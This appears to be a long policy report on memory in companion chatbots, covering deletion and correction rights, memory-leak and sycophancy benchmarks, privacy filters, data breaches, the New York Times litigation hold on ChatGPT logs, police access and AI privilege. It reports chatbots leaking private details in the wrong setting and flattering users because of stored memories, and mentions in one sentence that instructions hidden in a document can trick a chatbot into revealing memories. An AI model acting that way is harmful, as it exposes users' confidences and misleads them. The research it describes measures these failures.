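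Expiry dates for individual notes might suit companion chatbots better. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, one interviewee asked for a "timed deletion function". A note such as "User has trouble sleeping" could then be deleted after a month unless the user chose to keep it.

### Disputing a judgement the user cannot see

A user can correct a stored fact such as "has stopped taking antidepressants" if it appears on a memory page. An inferred trait such as "may be depressed" is much harder to correct if the interface never shows it. In Europe, the user could demand a copy of all their personal data, including inferences, and then ask the provider to correct anything inaccurate. California also gives consumers a right to correct inaccurate information. To use either right against a hidden inference, the user has to suspect that it exists and the provider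 has to include it in its response.

Even then, it is unclear what would make such a judgement inaccurate. In *Nowak*, the case about exam papers, the EU Court of Justice said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A wrong answer in an exam is still an accurate record of what the candidate knew. A provider could argue that "may be depressed" accurately records its model's output. To prove the judgement wrong, the user might have to send medical records to the chatbot company, which would then hold more sensitive information about them.

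Users should be able to delete an inferred trait without having to disprove it. A provider may have a good reason to keep a safety label, but the user should at least be able to add an objection to it and have a person review it.

Correcting the chatbot in conversation may not help. The software has to interpret "I'm not depressed" like any other message, and could store it as "User denies being depressed". In the open-source projects that Feng and colleagues examined, whether a limit held depended on whether code or a prompt enforced it. Code can stop a note from reaching the model, while a prompt can only tell the model to ignore it. Some companions also recorded a user's refusal as another fact about the relationship. A user who selects "Don't mention this again" can't tell whether code or a prompt enforces the request.

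### When the history is the relationship

Other users are more afraid that the chatbot will forget. One of Chiu and Foote's participants said, "I'm worried about my conversation somehow being lost", and thought of the companion's memories as "her own experiences to keep". To someone like this, a strict limit on storage could feel more like a partner losing their memory than like protection.

A provider can also change a companion drastically without deleting any memories, because the companion's manner comes largely from the model. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, users kept their histories, but many felt that their companion had become someone else. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it in February 2026. Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down in September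 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed users about the closure. Some grieved as if someone had died, and others tried to rebuild their companion on another service.

These losses complicate the case for automatic deletion. New Jersey's proposed two-year limit would erase the beginning of a three-year relationship unless an exception applied. A provider could instead ask active users whether to keep older chats, and delete them automatically only when an account has been unused for a long time. A brief undo period would help people who delete everything while upset, since OpenAI says it cannot recover a deleted chat. Users who want immediate erasure should be able to skip the undo period.

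It would be unreasonable to make a company run an old model forever. Requiring it to give users several months' notice and a usable export before shutting down a companion seems much fairer.

### Taking the memory elsewhere

The GDPR lets people transfer data they gave one company to another in a machine-readable format, if the first company processed it on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators' guidelines include data the company observed while the person used its service, but exclude conclusions it drew. A user could therefore transfer a message about antidepressants but not the inference that they "may be depressed", although the separate right to a copy covers both. It is less clear whether users can transfer the chatbot's replies, which make up half of the conversation.

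Claude can import memories from other providers and export its own, a feature that Anthropic calls experimental. An export made by asking the old chatbot what it remembered would be incomplete, because chatbots' answers leave out much of what they have stored. The new chatbot would also have a different manner, so it might seem like a stranger even if it had personal details such as the user's divorce in its memory.

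Exporting also creates a second copy, so switching chatbots leaves a user's intimate records with two companies unless the user remembers to delete the old ones. The original provider could offer to erase its copy once the user confirms that the transfer worked.

### The other people in the chats

The divorced user's chats also mention a former husband, who may never have used the app. Claude's memory is designed to include the people in a user's life. The GDPR gives the former husband rights over information about him, but to use them he would first have to suspect that the information exists.

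Suppose a man asks a chatbot provider for all the data it holds about him, including what his former wife told the chatbot. Giving him full access could do more harm than good. The provider would have to search other people's private conversations for his name, and the results would show him what she had confided. If he was abusive, that could put her in danger. Under the GDPR, the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so the provider would have grounds to refuse.

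It makes more sense to limit what the provider does with such information. The chatbot can use details of the husband's behaviour to answer the user, but the provider doesn't need to build a searchable profile of him. A saved memory can say "former husband" instead of his full name, and the provider should remove information about him from any data it uses for training. One of Chiu and Foote's participants followed a stricter rule and told the chatbot nothing about other people that would be upsetting to say to their faces. This rule is admirable, but few people could follow it during a divorce.

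### What working control would require

Jarin and colleagues recommend that providers disclose everything about a user that can influence the chatbot's future behaviour, and that deleted information never appear again in its replies or actions. This is a good start, but a provider could follow the second recommendation by hiding a record it still holds. The law should also require providers to erase deleted information from storage, with a short list of exceptions.

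Users should be able to delete information with a single "forget this" button. Before erasing anything, the provider would show which chats, notes and summaries contain the information. It can do this only if each record keeps a link to its source. Afterwards, the provider would confirm what it had erased and what it had kept, why, and until when. Xu and colleagues argue that such a confirmation should come from the system and not from the model, because the model may describe its own memory incorrectly.

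After a user deletes a memory about their antidepressants, the software may store it again if other chats mention them. To prevent that, the provider would have to store an instruction such as "never remember the antidepressants", which is itself a health record. A general rule against remembering health information reveals less, but it would also stop the chatbot from remembering an allergy.

A regulator could test deletion without relying on the company's word. It could open ordinary-looking accounts, tell the chatbot invented details, delete those details, and wait until the provider's deadline had passed (at least 31 days for ChatGPT). It would then question the chatbot and compare its answers with those it gives to new accounts that never shared the details, to rule out lucky guesses.

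The regulator would have to ask many times. If a chatbot revealed a stored detail in 35% of its answers, and each answer was independent, a regulator who asked three times would miss the detail 27% of the time (0.65³). One who asked ten times would miss it about 1% of the time. The regulator should also give the chatbot everyday tasks. In one of Jarin and colleagues' tests, Replika revealed no health details when asked directly, but revealed them every time a task called for them.

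A provider may still have a user's deleted information even if the chatbot no longer brings it up. An inspector should also be able to trace a test account through the chat logs, search index, safety records and backups, and check that its deleted messages are not in the training data for the next model.

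## What personalisation gains users and what it costs in privacy

A user who deletes a memory loses any benefit it provided. But in experiments from 2025 and 2026, much of what chatbots can store seemed to do little for users, and some systems leaked far less than others while being just as helpful. These results only partly support the idea that a chatbot serves people less well when it knows less about them, so privacy rules may not always make chatbots less useful.

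### What memory does for users

Memory clearly helps when a task depends on facts about the user. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 729 tasks of writing a message on behalf of an invented person. The model wrote a helpful message in 34% of tasks without any memory, and in 95% when its prompt included the person's details. But on self-contained maths, science and programming tasks, none of the five memory systems they tested raised accuracy by much more than one percentage point.

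It is harder to show that memory makes people like a chatbot more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot could draw on earlier chats for some participants but not for others. Access to earlier chats made no measurable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the chatbot.

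A Google DeepMind trial had a similar result. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their previous conversations, another's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third group's had no personal information. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more competent or useful. All these ratings rose over the five days, even in the group whose chatbot had no personal information.

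Memory may also have led people to disclose more. The chat logs contained an average of 3.3 personal disclosures in the memory group and 3.0 in the group without personalisation. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although disclosures grew faster in the memory group. Users in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than users in the other group did. If larger studies confirm these results, memory leads users to disclose more personal information without noticing.

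The two trials are the best evidence on whether memory relieves loneliness or improves wellbeing, and neither found that it does. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. Akbulut and colleagues found that access to past chats made no difference to these outcomes either, but led people to see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool. Neither trial had much chance of detecting what a long relationship with a companion might offer, because the researchers assigned the topics, some of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed government policy, and nobody had a year of shared history with the chatbot.

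*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) is the study closest to everyday companion use. Over four months, 40 people wrote to a diary chatbot that always had a summary of their earlier conversations. In most sessions, the researchers also gave it more detailed memories, up to the complete history. Accuracy on standard recall tests rose from 20% with the summary alone to 70% with the complete history, but users' satisfaction did not change. Because every version had the summary, the study did not test how people would feel about a chatbot with no memory.

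Users seemed to care whether Luke picked up their references to the past. One user mentioned planning to relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model had the full history and could name the artists when the researchers asked directly, but it replied to the user with pleasant generalities. In 48 sessions where users referred to something from an earlier chat, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher when the reply showed that Luke remembered it. This is only a correlation, and from few sessions. The researchers found no such link when Luke brought up the past unprompted, which many companion apps are designed to do.

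Memory looks more useful in two smaller studies. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a chatbot for stress that remembered readings from a wearable device. Its users doubted its understanding of them less often than users of a version without this memory did. One said, "It didnt need me to explain too much about how I am feeling." Not having to explain is a benefit for someone in distress. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people rated a companion with memory slightly more helpful in its second week than in its first. But ratings in the DeepMind trial also rose without memory, so familiarity could explain that increase.

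### When a memory turns up in the wrong setting

Researchers measure the privacy risks of memory with tests based on contextual integrity, so whether a disclosure counts as a leak depends on who receives the information and why. A chatbot could avoid every leak by revealing nothing, so the tests also score whether it shared what the task required.

For the *CIMemories* test, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta (2025) invented ten people with about 147 personal facts each and gave models about 46 writing tasks per person. Whether a fact was appropriate to share depended on the recipient. High blood pressure, for example, belongs in a message to a doctor but not in a request to a financial adviser. The researchers had GPT-5 label the facts from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and scored only the facts that got the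 same label from all three.

They calculated two scores:

- **Violation** is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them.
- **Completeness** is the average share of necessary facts that it included.

The violation score rises with use because revealing a fact even once counts as a violation. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, that chance reaches 23% after five attempts. GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it attempted each task five times.

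Some leaks were blatant, such as a message to a human resources department that included the case number of the user's divorce. More often, models chose the right subject but shared too much about it. When writing to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones.

Qwen-3 32B and GPT-5 are now old models, but comparing them is still useful. Qwen-3 32B had a violation score of 69% and a completeness of 58%. GPT-5 leaked about a third as much and was almost as complete, at 57%, so better privacy does not always make a model less useful. Telling GPT-5 to be careful did involve a trade-off, because it then shared less of everything. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that the published data lacks many of the labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

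Goel and colleagues used a similar test in November 2026. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Luna with different memory systems.

| Memory system | Tasks with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful messages with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 34% | 33% |
| Details kept word for word in the prompt | 69% | 95% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Letta | 62% | 76% | 23% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 72% | 95% | 27% |
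| MilaMem | 58% | 75% | 31% |
| MilaMem with a filter | 32% | 70% | 46% |

By the last measure, every memory system did worse than no memory until the researchers added a filter, a language model that checks each retrieved memory and withholds sensitive information unless the task clearly needs it. The filter reduced the share of tasks with a leak by 26 percentage points and the share of helpful messages by only five points.

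Products may leak less than this, because the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna without step-by-step reasoning, and such reasoning had reduced leaks in one of the *CIMemories* experiments. Some newer models also leak less. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives two examples in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed a task without leaking anything, while other AI agents leaked on the same task. But further training can make a model more likely to leak. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model that developers had tuned to be helpful could mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

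Most of these tests involve messages to other people, whereas a companion chatbot mostly talks to its user, who already knows the facts. Memories can still make its replies to the user worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories from one part of a person's life distorted answers about another, such as memories of school affecting the answer to a medical question. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. The rate in everyday use is surely lower, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three replies went wrong.

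Llama 4 Maverick failed 59% of the cases where it should have used a memory and 59% of those where it should not have. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% and 18%, respectively. Better judgement about relevance therefore improved both results.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers could sometimes infer from a routine text by Claude Opus 4.6 that a particular memory had been in the model's prompt, even though the text never mentioned it. A filter that searched replies for sensitive words would miss this kind of leak.

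### Flattery and influence

Memory can also make a chatbot agree with its user too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a companion has stored a user's belief that their colleagues are jealous. When the user mentions a bad performance review, the chatbot might treat it as more proof of jealousy without asking whether the criticism was fair.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with questions that called for a neutral answer and memories that revealed what the user believed. The median failure rate was 98%, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the time. As with their other test, they had chosen difficult cases. But failures fell substantially when they removed the memories, so the models' general tendency to flatter does not explain all of them. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests three popular memory systems and also concludes that they may increase sycophancy. The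 effect varies by model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles made several models more agreeable, but not Llama 4 Scout.

Withholding sensitive facts from a model may not reduce sycophancy much. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same questions with different user profiles. Only 5.5% of the sycophancy cases depended on a few particular profiles, and most occurred with nearly any profile. Giving a model any information about the user seems to make it more agreeable.

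Evidence is mixed on whether stored traits help a chatbot change people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues describe two earlier persuasion experiments. In one, tailoring political arguments to a person's background and opinions had only a small effect. In the other, messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive and affected how much people were willing to pay. In the DeepMind trial, memory did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions, though it may have made them more likely to accept plausible ones. That trial used only facts participants had stated, so it did not measure how much influence a companion gains by inferring that someone is lonely.

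### When a memory is worth using

The choice that a chatbot's software has to make can be written as a rule. It should use a memory only if the expected benefit to the task exceeds the weighted privacy cost:

B > w × p × H

B is how much the memory should improve the reply, p is the chance that using it causes harm, and H is how bad that harm would be. B and H use the same scale, here from 0 to 10. The weight w is how much this user cares about privacy compared with a better reply.

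The next table applies the rule to the memory "User has stopped taking antidepressants and has trouble sleeping." All the numbers are invented, and w is 2.

| The user's request | B | p | H | w × p × H | Use the memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why do I feel dizzy and shaky?" | 8 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| "Write to my manager and ask for a later start." | 1 | 0.9 | 8 | 14.4 | No |
| "Suggest a quiet weekend trip." | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.2 | No |

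Stopping antidepressants suddenly can cause dizziness, so the memory could lead to much better advice in the first conversation. In the second, the same fact would probably reach a different recipient, the user's employer, and serve a different purpose.

The user's attitude to privacy hardly affects the result in these two cases. The weight would have to exceed 20 to rule out using the memory in the first, or fall below about 0.14 to justify using it in the second. But for the weekend trip, a weight of 1 lowers the cost to 0.6 and makes the memory worth using. Reasonable people will disagree about cases like this one, so users should be able to set the weight themselves, perhaps by choosing which subjects a companion may raise unprompted.

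*CIMemories* scored only facts judged the same way under three very different attitudes to privacy, so its cases resemble the first two rows. A model's failures on these cases are mistakes, and correcting them would not require users to give up anything they want.

The common retrieval formula adds similarity, recency and importance, and has no term for who will read the reply. A better rule would also consider the recipient and the possible harm, but software would have to estimate both and would sometimes be wrong.

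Storage needs its own rule, because a note can leak even if the chatbot never uses it. A note is worth keeping only if the net benefit of its likely future uses exceeds the expected harm from a leak or misuse. The longer a note is kept, the greater the chance that it will leak, while most notes become less useful with age. A note about a food allergy could be worth keeping for years, but one about a single sleepless night probably isn't worth keeping for more than a few weeks.

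### Filters and separate vaults

A provider can filter facts before storing them. In Goel and colleagues' test, users gave instructions such as not to retain health information, and a language model checked every new fact against those instructions. Without the filter, MilaMem stored everything. With it, the system could still recall up to 16% of the forbidden facts, and it lost 16% of the permitted ones. The checks also take extra computing time, and filtering memory does not remove the same facts from the chat log.

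Dash and colleagues tried to protect users by rewriting their messages before ChatGPT received them. In more than 94% of the rewritten messages, the sensitive information could no longer be inferred, and the messages kept most of their original meaning. This approach would suit someone with a factual question about sleep, but it suits companion chatbots less well because a person who confides in one usually wants it to know whose problem it is.

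A more ambitious design keeps exact private details out of the chatbot's searchable memory. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, built a system that looks for 37 types of private information, including names, bank accounts, diagnoses and treatments. It stores the exact detail in a protected vault and a vaguer version in the searchable memory, where the name of an antidepressant might become "a medication". When a later request needs the exact detail, the system asks for the user's consent to retrieve it. If the user refuses, it answers from the vaguer version.

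The researchers tested the vault system with 100 invented users and 5,400 requests. When a request needed only the user's preferences, a chatbot with the full history revealed unnecessary private details in 16% of replies, compared with 0.3% for the vault system. The vault system never asked for consent unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where it should have. When users refused consent, about 1% of replies still revealed the details. A language model rated the vault system's replies at least as good as those of other memory systems in at least 77% of comparisons. The vault system processed 13% to 30% more text than the other systems, which seems a modest increase.

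The list of private information suits a bank better than a companion chatbot. Wang and colleagues class coping strategies, reactions to stress and preferred mental-health topics as non-private preferences, so these stay in the searchable memory. A companion's provider would need a much broader list, and feelings are harder for software to recognise than account numbers. The test also counted only exact details, although vague ones can identify a person in combination. The provider holds both the vault and its keys, so the design protects users from accidental disclosure by the chatbot but not from the company that runs it.

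### Separate topics, phones and sealed hardware

Another option is to confine each memory to one topic, so that notes about health are available only in conversations about health. Since 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to do something similar manually by creating projects with separate memories. But memories often depend on one another. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* points out that a note calling the user only "he" may make no sense without the note that gives his name. A companion with strict divisions might also fail to connect a user's insomnia with their divorce. Dividing memories by topic also would not have stopped GPT-5 from giving the financial aid office too much financial information.

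Storing memories on the user's phone protects privacy further, because the provider has no permanent collection to search or lose. But if the language model still runs on the provider's servers, the phone has to send the relevant notes with each message, and users must trust the company not to keep them. Running the model on the phone avoids this, but models small enough for a phone are weaker. Local storage also means that an abusive partner who can unlock the phone might read everything, and that a user who loses the phone could lose the whole relationship with the companion unless they have an encrypted backup.

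Sealed hardware is meant to let people use a powerful model while keeping their conversations private from the provider. The server's processor decrypts the conversation only inside a protected area that the company's staff cannot read. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks a signed statement of which software is running in that area. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. A companion chatbot could keep its memories encrypted on the server, with the key on the user's phone, and decrypt them only to write a reply.

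The provider would have to pay for suitable hardware and let outside experts inspect its software. Staff could no longer read conversations to investigate complaints, and software for detecting suicidal users would have to run inside the sealed area. Attackers can also breach the sealed area. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from such areas on Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which outsiders rarely have but the data centre's operator always has.

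None of this hardware improves the chatbot's judgement. A model on a perfectly secure server could still mention the user's antidepressants in a letter to their manager, so a companion chatbot would also need a filter.

### Which part of the conflict is technical

Some problems with personalisation are technical rather than commercial. Even if a provider earned a fixed fee and had no other use for its users' chats, its chatbot would still bring up memories in the wrong setting and flatter users because of what it knew about them. The large differences between models suggest that providers can reduce these problems considerably without making companions forget.

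This provider would have little reason to keep every conversation in a form its staff could read. Luke's users were as satisfied with a summary as with the complete history, which required the model to process 22 times as much text. A provider could keep a short summary and a few notes on its servers, and let users who want the full record store it encrypted with their own key. Users would lose very little under this design, though companies that train models on chats or use them to choose advertisements would give up valuable data.

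Charging a subscription would not entirely remove the commercial motive, because a company still earns more from people who stay. Memory can also make a chatbot seem more like a friend without making its user less lonely.

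## Breaches, lawsuits and police requests

Even if a provider never trains on its users' chats or uses them to target advertisements, a hacker could steal them, or a court or the police could require the provider to hand them over. Users have no choice in these cases, and often the provider doesn't either.

### Leaks from companion apps

In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found a server streaming private conversations between people and their AI companions as they happened. The server belonged to Imagime Interactive, the Hong Kong developer of the companion apps Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, according to teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. The developer had not set a password or other access control, so anyone who knew the server's address could read the messages. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two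 AI companion apps* reports that the server exposed 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 people.

A much larger leak, from the app Chat & Ask AI, came to light in January 2026. The app passes users' messages to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) says an independent researcher reached 300 million messages from more than 25 million users through an exposed database. IDStrong's *What You Need to Know about the Chat & Ask AI Data Breach* puts the totals at 380 million messages and 18 million users. Some people had asked the app to write suicide notes, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. A user might have picked Claude in this app because they trusted Anthropic, but the app's developer, Codeway, kept its own copy of the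 conversation. Codeway reportedly fixed the fault within hours of learning about it.

In both cases, researchers found the data open to anyone, but this does not show that a criminal had copied it. Other companion apps have lost data to thieves. In October 2024, the companion platform Muah.ai revealed that a hacker had stolen a large database of chats, many of them sexually explicit, according to Browning. In March 2026, someone stole data from Cuties AI, a sexual companion platform, and it later appeared on a public hacking forum. The data included 144,000 email addresses and the prompts users had written to generate sexual images, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach*. The email addresses make such a leak especially dangerous because a blackmailer can use them to identify who wrote the prompts and send them threats.

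As of December 2026, none of these four companies appears to have been fined for its leak. Italy's fine against Replika's developer did not involve a breach.

Security failures often had basic causes. *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026), by the mobile security company Oversecured, describes one app that contained its developer's private key for Google Cloud, which anyone who took the app apart could find. Stored memories add a further risk, because an attacker who gets into an account, or who tricks the chatbot with instructions hidden in a document, may be able to make it reveal them. They are also more convenient for a thief than chat logs, because software has already picked out sensitive details, such as a divorce or antidepressant use, from months of small talk.

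### How a lawsuit overrides a promise to delete

In the United States, a company that is sued, or can see a lawsuit coming, must stop its routine deletion of relevant records, which is called a litigation hold. The hold overrides the company's privacy policy, since a company could otherwise avoid preserving evidence by promising customers to delete it. A judge can penalise a company that lets evidence disappear, for example by telling the jury to assume that the evidence would have hurt the company's case.

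The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these might show the chatbot reproducing their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, in separate storage, any ChatGPT logs it would normally have erased. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had chosen to delete.

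OpenAI did not tell users until 5 June that it was keeping deleted conversations, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Someone who deleted a conversation about antidepressants on 20 May would have seen it disappear from the screen as usual, while OpenAI moved a copy into separate storage for a legal dispute about newspaper articles.

OpenAI argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang (2025), in her *Order* of 16 May, was not persuaded that the deleted chats resembled the rest. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who got around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, then heard about the lawsuit and deleted all their chats. If such users were more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the remaining ones would understate the copying. She also noted that OpenAI had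 taken months to answer whether it was legally unable to keep the chats or just unwilling.

Her concern was reasonable, but the order was extremely broad for a case about news articles. OpenAI had told the court that it had no way to preserve only the conversations involving the publishers' work. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that this was false and that OpenAI had already built tools to search its logs. If they are right, the company could have proposed a much narrower hold, and most people's deleted chats could have stayed deleted.

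OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025. The duty continues for accounts that the New York Times has flagged, according to Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (2025). According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company still stores some data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team can access. It no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

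### Twenty million conversations as evidence

The publishers also wanted to read the logs, and OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then offered to search for conversations involving the publishers instead. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

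Few of the people whose chats were in the sample had anything to do with the case. If OpenAI had 20 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and someone with 300 conversations had about a 26% chance that at least one was in the sample (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). The 20 billion total is hypothetical, but it is consistent with the "tens of billions" in the court papers.

According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang found that three safeguards adequately protected privacy: the sample was a small fraction of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the material. These safeguards make publication unlikely, but they do less to stop a lawyer or expert from recognising someone they know in the logs.

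OpenAI tried to remove such details from the sample it delivered in December 2025. It made over 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version the following month. The episode shows how hard it is to anonymize intimate conversations and keep them useful as evidence.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs predate OpenAI's filter to block the reproduction of protected text. OpenAI had to remove identifying details from these logs as well.

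The two sides disagree about what the 20 million conversations prove. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or about one in 830,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers say OpenAI skewed the sample by deleting over a million of the selected conversations and substituting others, and they have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on this. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides have also asked Stein to decide without a trial whether the training was lawful, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

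A companion chatbot's provider could face the same demands in a case about a suicide or a misleading advertisement. In a private dispute, the other side can also request chats directly from the user. If the woman who wrote about her antidepressants were fighting for custody of her children, her former husband's lawyer could ask her for relevant chats, and deleting them at that point could count as destroying evidence.

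### What the police can demand

American police who want chats from a provider usually rely on the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and early computer storage in mind. In practice, it works roughly like this:

| Legal process | Who approves it | What it can usually obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury | Name, payment details and login records |
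| Court order under the Act | A judge, if specific facts suggest the records are relevant | Other account records, but not the text of chats |
| Search warrant | A judge, if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Chats, saved memories and other stored content |
| Emergency request | Nobody; the provider decides | What the provider chooses to disclose to prevent death or serious injury |

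It is unclear how far the Act protects chatbot conversations. One part covers services that carry messages between users, but someone talking to a companion chatbot is not messaging another user. Another part covers companies that store or process data for the public, but only if the customer has not authorised them to access the contents for other purposes. A provider whose terms allow it to train on chats or use them to choose ads might therefore fall outside that protection. Users who accepted those terms probably did not expect them to affect what the police can obtain.

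The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, could fill this gap. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people cannot expect privacy in records they give to a bank or phone company. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a phone company's records of a customer's movements because those records revealed so much about the person's life. A year of conversations with a companion chatbot surely reveals more. The People-First Chatbot Act's warrant rule would make this protection depend less on how courts apply these precedents.

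Police can also search the user's home or phone. Storing chats on the user's own device keeps them from the provider, but not from officers with a warrant for the device.

### When a provider contacts the police itself

Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, though it does not require them to look for it. For most other dangers, the law allows providers to disclose information in an emergency but does not require them to.

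OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers look at conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and that it may contact the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month, it announced an exception for teenagers in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach.

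Deciding when to report a user to the police is hard. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia, Canada, over conversations about violence. It considered telling the police but decided that the threat was not imminent enough. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

A looser threshold for reporting users to the police might prevent a killing, but it will also bring officers to the homes of people who were venting anger or writing fiction. This risk is greater with companion chatbots because role-play is a large part of what they offer. Police should not visit someone for typing a threat as a fictional gangster. Providers should have a trained person read the context before any report, disclose only what the police need to find the person in danger, and publish how often they report users. They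 should also describe the policy in the app, since a character may have told the user that their chats are private.

### Are conversations with AI privileged?

A legal privilege lets someone keep certain communications out of evidence even when they are relevant. The leading case on AI chats concerns Bradley Heppner, a former executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording conversations in which he worked through possible defences with Claude. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents.

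In a *Memorandum* of 17 February, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) rejected that argument in what he believed was the country's first ruling on the question. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff also denied them work-product protection, which separately covers material that lawyers prepare for litigation. He suggested that the answer might have been different if a lawyer had directed Heppner to use Claude.

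Judge Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality is open to challenge. The law firm Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* points out that courts regularly recognise privilege for emails on other companies' servers, many of which have similar disclaimers. A week before his ruling, a federal court had also gone the other way on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protecting material that a plaintiff without a lawyer had prepared with AI. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the two cases. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere.

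Neither case involved a companion chatbot. The closest existing protection for conversations with one is the psychotherapist-patient privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised for federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The privilege covers licensed professionals, and a companion chatbot has no licence, so it probably would not protect a user's messages about depression. Some states also protect patients who reasonably but wrongly believe that they are talking to a licensed therapist. If a Character.AI character gave a user a false licence number, the user could try that argument, but those rules refer to the therapist as a person.

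### Should there be a new privilege?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege" that would treat talking to an AI more like talking to a lawyer or doctor. The best argument for it comes from *Jaffee*, where the Court reasoned that patients will not speak openly if a therapist may have to repeat their words in court, so without a privilege much of the evidence would never exist. A privilege would help patients, and courts would lose little evidence. Many people now tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else, and some cannot afford a therapist. It seems unfair that a wealthier person who tells a therapist about a divorce should have more protection than someone who tells a chatbot the same things.

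The legal scholar Ira Robbins argues in *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff cites, that recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship. A therapist can lose their licence for breaching their duties to a patient, but a chatbot cannot. Justice Scalia objected in his *Jaffee* dissent that people may get more comfort from their mothers than from therapists, yet American law generally has no privilege for what they tell their mothers. Conversations with friends generally aren't privileged either, so a chatbot marketed as a friend has a weak claim to privilege.

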